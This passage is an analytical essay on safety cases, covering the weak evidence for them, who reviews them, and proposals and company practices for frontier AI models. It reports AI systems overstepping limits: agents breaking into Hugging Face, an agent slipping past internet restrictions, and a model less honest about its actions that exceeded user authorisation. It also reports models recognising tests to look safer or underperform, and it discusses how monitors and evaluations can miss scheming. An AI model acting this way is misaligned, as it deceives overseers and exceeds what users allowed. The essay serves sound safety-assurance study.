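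- succeed where they are suitable;
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
- allocate responsibility better;
- organise information more effectively;
- help with modern certification problems;
- offer an efficient route to certification;
- provide a practical way to establish due diligence.

The seven do not include a claim that assurance cases lead to fewer accidents. The first is also nearly true by definition, unless someone specifies in advance where assurance cases are suitable. Many interviewees were positive about assurance cases, and their experience deserves some weight. They know whether writing a case helped them understand a system, but they are much less able to judge whether it prevented an accident, because they haven't seen what would have happened without it. People who have spent years on a method may also overrate it.

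Habli and colleagues, prominent safety-case researchers, conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak and that their field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". They describe the reports of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. In 2020 Graydon derived more testable hypotheses that one kind of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument. The hypotheses are also not evidence in themselves, and no controlled study appears to have shown that safety cases reduce accidents.

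Few people have measured whether the alternatives to safety cases are effective either. Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether a safety-case regime is better than those alternatives, and in what conditions. Commercial aviation's software record is at least as good as that of any industry with safety cases. But aviation also has experienced regulators, thorough accident investigations and designs that change slowly, so one can't attribute the record to its checklists.

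### Why a controlled experiment is so hard

The biggest obstacle to measuring whether safety cases prevent accidents is that accidents are rare. As an invented example, suppose that companies without safety cases average one serious accident every ten years, and that writing safety cases would halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47 accidents in the group without safety cases and half as many in the other. They would have to follow about 47 companies in each group for ten years. The two groups would also have to be alike in every other important way, and half the companies would have to let researchers bar them from writing a safety case.

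Building the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, would avoid some of these problems, but Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay for it. They list other obstacles, including a shortage of published cases, companies' inability to share data, and a lack of funding for such slow work.

It is easier to compare an industry before and after it adopts safety cases, but the results are harder to interpret. After Piper Alpha, for example, British offshore operators had to write safety cases, but the government also moved their supervision to a different regulator and changed other rules. If accidents then became less frequent, any of these changes or better technology could have been the cause.

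Habli and colleagues propose studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to improve safety. Their example compares three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case drawn in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether the engineers better understand how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count the safety events caused by the software over five years.

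They expect the effect of an assurance case on safety to depend on the system. A clearer argument may make very little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary airliner, because engineers already know the hazards well, but it may reduce the number of safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If this is right, assurance cases should be most useful for new systems with learned components. This is only a hypothesis, and a rival hypothesis is that nobody can write a good case for a system they understand so poorly.

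They also warn that too much formality could make the case worse by making it harder for people to talk to each other and hiding doubts that don't fit the notation. Researchers could check this with an observational study, which would be much cheaper than an experiment but would need companies to let them watch real projects, including unsuccessful ones.

### Who reviews the cases

The studies don't show whether a typical safety case is any good, so a lot depends on who examines each one. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, a government authority has to approve the system and can demand audits or more tests. In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether to approve the system. In the NHS, the clinician who approves the safety case usually works for the organisation that wrote it.

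Britain's vehicle regulators have considered approving an automated driving system separately from the car, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the regulators foresee that a supplier might withhold information from the car maker and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Both reviews could then miss a defeater that depends on how the system and the car fit together, such as a camera mounted lower than the supplier assumed.

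Private assessors could supply some of the missing expertise. In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for building a market in third-party AI assurance. The department valued the whole British AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were removed. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. These figures don't measure the quality of assessments, which could be poor even in a large market.

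The plan recognises that buyers struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones. It proposes that a group of professional and standards bodies draw up a voluntary code of ethics, with certification of individual assessors as a later step. It also promises work on the skills assessors need and the information developers should give them, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certification would help buyers identify competent assessors, but it would not remove an assessor's interest in being hired again. The Nimrod's reviewers at QinetiQ, a large and technically capable company, did not fail for lack of qualifications.

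The government's website now labels the roadmap as a paper of the Labour government of 2024 to 2026. It is unclear how much of the plan will survive. As a policy paper, it did not require anyone to have an AI system independently assessed, so most systems in Britain still get an outside review only if the developer or a customer asks for one.

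## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

An emergency brake has one function, so its developers can describe the roads it has to work on and list the ways it can go wrong. By contrast, millions of people may use the same general-purpose language model to write code, summarise documents or operate other software, and some of them will try to misuse it. In 2024 researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable of these models, which they call frontier models. The proposals mostly cover catastrophes and leave out everyday errors.

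### Two proposals from 2024

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, give developers a procedure with six steps:

1. Define the whole system and the decision about deploying it.
2. Specify which outcomes would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody will steal the model.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, for example a model together with a classifier that checks its output.
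5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one.

The last step is meant to prevent fallacious composition, the mistake of concluding that a whole system is safe because each part is. This matters a lot for agents, since a company may run many copies of one model at once. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case that covered each agent separately could have missed that danger.

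For steps 5 and 6, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause the catastrophe, even if someone asks it to.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the catastrophe even if the model tried to cause it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the catastrophe but won't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

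The fourth is for models much more capable than people, and it requires a separate case for trusting the advisers.

Trustworthiness is also hard to argue for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such an argument might look like. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest answers are easier to defend. The sketch makes four claims: the model has become good at debate, a model that is good at debate is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A developer could test the first claim directly. The second is about what training does to a model, and the sketch lists research problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. To support the third, the developer would keep training the model while people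 use it. The evidence would then depend on retraining, which is unusual because retraining normally invalidates evidence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on what a finished safety case should contain and who should read it. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. All of them start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The paper illustrates the four parts of a case with a hypothetical model.

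| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, setting and period for which the case holds | A model that anyone with a free account can use, until people have improved it by a set amount |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | A chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Why the model meets the objectives | It doesn't cross any of several capability "red lines" |
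| Evidence | What supports the arguments | Test results, a report from outside testers, expert advice on the red lines, a forecast of later improvements |

The scope is the most original part. People can make a released model more capable with better prompts, extra software or further training, so the developer has to test for more than the model can do at release. The example allows for a year of expected progress in prompts and software, plus some extra training. Once improvements reach that limit, the developer has to write a new case.

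By the rule of three, operating experience alone could show that the objective is met only after about 30 million years without such an event, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument that the model lacks the capability. Buhl and colleagues say they don't claim that a case like their example would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

They also distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for managing the risks of all its frontier models. A framework might say that the company will add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A developer could show that it had fully followed this policy and still not have a safety case, because it would also have to argue that models below that level are safe enough.

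### An argument that a model can't carry out cyberattacks

The most detailed early example of an inability argument is a template by Goemans and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which came out of work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in the setting where the developer wants to deploy it, and they break this down into more specific claims until test results can support them. A simplified branch, with an invented threat, would look like this:

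- **Top claim:** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this deployment.
  - **Threat model:** The model does not enable a person with little training to break into a company's network.
    - **Proxy task:** The model can't complete an attack on a simulated company network.
      - **Test settings:** The testers gave the model suitable software, enough time and several attempts.
        - **Result:** The model failed every attempt.

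A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. A proxy task stands in for the real attack, which nobody can ethically carry out as a test. The developer argues that a model able to enable the real attack could also complete the proxy task, so a model that can't complete the task can't enable the attack.

The conclusion follows deductively from the premises, but the premises are hard to meet. The proxy task must be no harder than the real attack. If it leaves out the help that a human attacker would provide, a model might fail the task and still be dangerous when used by someone who could get it past the difficult steps. The testers must also have brought out the model's full ability, since poor software or a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

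The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing the task on each independent attempt. It will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. An attacker who could try a hundred times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even with perfect tests, the developer has to show that the list of threat models is complete. The template includes a separate claim about novel attacks for this purpose. Feakins and colleagues criticised that claim for resting directly on evidence, and Barrett and colleagues had difficulty with it when they tried to quantify their confidence in the template.

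### Why the argument no longer works for the strongest models

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) called the inability argument probably the cleanest way to show that the models of that time would not cause a catastrophe. But it warned that developers would need other arguments once they could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. However, the inability argument for cyberattacks depends on the model failing the proxy task, and the developer can no longer say that it does.

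OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

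Passing a proxy task is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the claim that a model is safe without proving that it is dangerous. The developer can still argue that safeguards are good enough or that the model can be trusted, but these arguments need quite different evidence. An inability argument for a weak model mostly needs test results, while an argument about safeguards has to cover the systems around the model, which someone has to build and maintain.

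Safeguards can be expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment while it improved its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A developer therefore has a financial reason to keep claiming inability for as long as it can, which is another reason for outsiders to check the proxy tasks.

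Inability arguments are still useful for weaker models, and perhaps for other kinds of harm that the strongest models can't yet cause. But a developer that relies on one needs to know in advance what it will argue when the model's successor passes the test for dangerous capabilities.

### When a model recognises a test

All the arguments about a model's behaviour depend on tests, and a test result is only useful if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which cannot tell a test track from a public road, a capable language model can sometimes detect that it is probably being tested, because the scenario seems artificial or offers an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave.

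If a model recognises that it is being tested, this can distort the results in either direction. The model might do worse than it could on a capability test, so that a failure no longer shows inability, or behave better than it would in ordinary use on a test of whether it can be trusted. This can happen without a long-term plan, because training may have taught the model that certain situations call for especially careful behaviour.

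A calculation shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a model is safe, and has a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.95. An unsafe model passes with probability 0.30 if it doesn't recognise the test, but always passes if it does. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes | Engineer's belief in safety after a pass |
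|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 76% |
| Half | 0.65 | 59% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 51% |
| All | 1.00 | 49% |

In the last row, passing is very weak evidence that the model is unsafe, because a safe model occasionally fails by accident and an unsafe one never does. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, since whatever reveals that one is a test probably reveals the others too.

There is some experimental evidence that this happens. Feakins and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The study also found that the models behaved better when they were aware of being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. A safety case that cited only the two percentages could therefore overstate the reduction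 in risk.

One partial remedy is to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. In guidelines published in late September 2026, OpenAI recommends tracking this and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the words "this looks like a test" are a useful sign of recognition. Their absence is less informative because a model can omit things from its written reasoning, so a measured recognition rate of 5%, for example, is better understood as a minimum.

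Tests can also miss a problem because it is rare. Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says he noticed while thinking about safety cases that some problems may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, if a model does something seriously wrong in 1 of 100,000 conversations, there is less than a 10% chance that it will happen in 10,000 test conversations. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

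### What OpenAI asks of its own teams

OpenAI's September guidelines are the most specific public account of how a developer might use safety cases during training. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. Before a frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues, the team writes a safety argument that covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
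2. Someone else writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the argument, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.
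5. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

Several of these steps match advice from the older literature. The dissenting report is a small version of Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, and under step 5 an unresolved defeater is a reason to stop. Safety also counts in performance reviews, and the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety argument. This should give the person who signs the argument a reason to be careful, though it might also make them reluctant to admit that it has failed.

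The individual vetoes are a strong rule on paper, but all three named reviewers work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the vetoes and would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right because waiting for actual harm gives very little warning, which is also why safety performance indicators are useful.

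OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and says that the complexity of AI models makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model. Mowshowitz thinks that even a company that did everything on the list would lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

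OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and from employee use to release. Its wording on oversight is looser than that of the September guidelines, because it says that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation shows that bad test results can change a release decision, but not that a safety case made the difference, because the company could have reached the same decision from the test results alone.

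### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the outside assessors

Anthropic's policy used to include a commitment to something very close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its policy around Risk Reports, in which it describes the threats, its models' capabilities and the safeguards in place, and then assesses the remaining risk. In a pilot report published earlier, it had judged the risk of sabotage by one of its models to be very low but not negligible.

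These reports are the closest thing to a public safety case for a real frontier model. A reader can disagree with a particular step in the argument, which is impossible with a table of test scores. Their advantage over a conventional safety case is that a report on risk doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for much the same reason. But a report can describe a risk well without committing anyone to act on it.

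Google DeepMind's framework keeps the term "safety case". If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must develop safeguards and a safety case for them. An internal governance body then decides whether the case is adequate before general release. The framework also sets earlier alert thresholds, and when a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the planned response. Because these requirements depend on capability, a model that stays below every threshold needs only evidence that it does so, which amounts to an inability argument.

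| Document | Concerns a real model | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 cyber template, the debate sketch and Anthropic's three sketches | No | The whole argument |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes | The argument, with sensitive parts removed |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Yes, according to OpenAI | The guidelines for writing them |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases | When a model reaches a critical level | The framework that requires them |

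No completed safety case from OpenAI appears to be public, so outsiders can't yet judge whether its cases are as good as its guidelines. Publishing the cases in full would be unwise, because a case about cyberattacks, for example, may describe weak points in the safeguards. OpenAI could instead let a few outsiders read the full versions and report on them.

Developers have begun to do this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

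- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The lack of observed subversion attempts supports the third claim only to the extent that the fourth is true. If the fourth is false, the second and third claims both lose most of their support. A good assessment would therefore start with detectability, even though opening with a long record of internal use without incidents would make the case look stronger to a casual reader.

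Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen, but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. Anthropic has promised METR's staff something closer to that. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026), they will get "employee-like access", except to a few categories of information such as the design of the models. METR also took part in an earlier pilot at OpenAI, and said the company redacted some of the findings it could share.

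### Whether the comparison with older industries holds

People who recommend safety cases for frontier AI usually mention that nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-engineering tradition at York, lay this reasoning out step by step:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that people can transfer to frontier AI.
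3. Therefore developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that the second step supports the third only if AI developers transfer the relevant techniques, and not just the name.

The first step is true, but the record of safety cases in those industries is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone has measured whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on practitioners' favourable opinions.

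Feakins and colleagues accept the second step for many techniques. They think hazard logs and risk assessments would transfer well, and that developers already do some of this work when they publish test results. They expect much less from formal proof, which has been hard to apply even to more modest software. They also compare the capability levels in AI companies' frameworks to safety integrity levels, which specify how much engineers must reduce a risk. The comparison is loose, because a capability level indicates how dangerous a model could be, and someone still has to work out how much risk reduction that requires.

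Their main objection is that the condition isn't met. In the older industries, engineers look for hazards before they design anything, then try to remove each hazard, reduce it or justify accepting what is left. Much of the AI literature is about deciding whether a finished model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment decisions, though they say their method could be adapted to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case for a finished model shows only that the developer couldn't find a problem at the end of development.

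They sketch how a fuller analysis might deal with a model's knowledge of weapons. The knowledge comes from the training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because there is too much data to check. Training on human feedback makes the model less willing to share what it knows, but some people get around this, so the developer adds further training. Feedback also tends to make models flatter their users, and someone has to decide whether to accept that side effect and record the decision. A safety case that began at release would describe the finished safeguards but leave out these decisions.

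Other criticisms concern details. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but that doesn't make the idea bad, and OpenAI's dissenting report serves much the same purpose.

Hilton and colleagues, who listed open problems for AI safety cases, imply that arguments from company culture are relevant only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues disagree, and think it is more important for an organisation to be careful when its model is more capable and less transparent. The two views can be reconciled, because a good safety culture can be necessary for a dangerous system but still be far too weak, as evidence, to show that the system is safe.

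Their own solution has gaps too. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a conventional risk assessment would appear to treat the severity as infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so applying ALARP literally would rule out deployment. Before using ALARP, someone would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a tolerable probability, as Buhl and colleagues do in their example.

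There are at least three good replies to the critique as a whole. One is that newer practice partly meets the condition. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for a written argument before a training run continues. This is well before release, but the company has already chosen the model's design and initial training data by then. Buhl and colleagues also mention cases that developers begin before a system exists and keep updating.

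Early hazard analysis also has limits when nobody can predict what training will produce. An aircraft designer who moves a hot pipe away from a fuel tank knows what the change will do, but a developer who removes some documents from the training data has to test the model to find out whether this removed a capability. Late tests are therefore more important for AI than for aircraft, but the early analysis is still necessary.

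Finally, step 3 could still be true even if the comparison with industry fails, because an explicit argument can expose a missing threat or an unjustified threshold whether or not such arguments helped the nuclear industry. Feakins and colleagues have shown that supporters of safety cases can't rely on the authority of those industries without further justification, but not that they are wrong to want explicit arguments.

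### Whether writing a case distorts people's judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, but commercial pressure may make the problem more serious for frontier AI developers, since one that waits six months may lose its place to a competitor.

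Greenblatt also doubts that developers could honestly reach a high standard. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he thinks that quite favourable evidence about a future model might reduce his probability that it is scheming to about 3%, but he gives only about a 15% chance that the evidence will be that good. To get from 3% to an existential risk of 0.25%, the evidence in the rest of the case would have to be 13 times as likely if the model were safe as if it weren't.

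In the invented example above, a safe model passes the test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.30, a ratio of about 3. A developer would need three such passes with independent errors to reach a combined ratio of 13. If an unsafe model recognised half the tests, the ratio would fall to about 1.5 and the developer would need seven. Greenblatt's percentages are his own guesses, and someone who starts with a much lower probability of scheming would need less evidence. But it is hard to think of seven tests of the same model that wouldn't share most of their weaknesses.

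Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a bad safety case. A proper one would collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is roughly what he wants developers to do instead. This is a fair defence of safety cases in theory, but a company under pressure could easily produce the bad kind and call it a safety case.

Clymer replies that he expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and that working on them improved his own understanding of how to reduce AI risks. But he is describing researchers who study the problem, so he could be right about them while Greenblatt is right about product teams with a release date.

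OpenAI's dissenting report is a practical way to guard against this kind of bias. A company could check whether it works by counting how often a dissent leads to a change in the model, the safeguards or the schedule. If the count stays at zero for a year while incidents continue, the report has probably become a formality.

### Whether the basic concepts fit a highly capable model

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety-assurance community, raises a more fundamental difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He argues that anyone who applies the usual methods to an advanced AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these are the same problems that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field about what agents and goals are. The difficulties begin with three concepts that an engineer has to define before writing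 any claims.

If the developer draws the system boundary too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks the developer is responsible for, and if it draws the boundary too widely, it has to answer for things it can't control. The boundary is harder to draw for an agent than for a car's brake, because the brake's parts stay the same while the car is moving, but an agent can write new programs or use other services while it runs. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. Any sensible boundary drawn beforehand would have left that chatbot outside the system, but its answers could have influenced what the agent did.

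**The operating domain.** SMIRK's developers could limit their claim to country roads in daylight. Buhl and colleagues expect the equivalent for a frontier model to be widespread, open-ended use by many people, which excludes very little. Long notes that safety engineers usually consider only a system's intended use, not deliberate attacks. Doing the same for a frontier model would leave out much of what worries people, including nearly every threat in the cyber template.

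The third concept is harm. Long says that its definitions vary, and they do in the proposals for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but use 1,000 deaths in their worked example. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage exceeds such a threshold, and who decides. Harm would be even harder to define if people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems and could no longer take them back.

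One can reply that engineers have always drawn these lines by convention. SMIRK's boundary left out the radar and the brakes, which was acceptable because the developers stated this openly and someone else could assess those parts. A frontier developer could likewise choose a boundary, list its assumptions about everything outside it, and check in operation whether they hold. Developers can also prepare for the many outcomes that everybody agrees are harmful, even if a definition of harm has three gaps.

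This works as long as people can tell when an assumption has failed. The manufacturer can measure the radar's failure rate. It is much less clear how to measure whether a very capable model has found a way of acting that its developers never considered, and Long argues that better paperwork won't settle it. The objection is therefore strongest against broad claims about systems with many uses. A company that uses a language model only to draft appointment letters for a hospital can describe the system, its use and the possible harms almost as precisely as SMIRK's developers did, but the company that trained the model and offers it to everyone can't be that precise.
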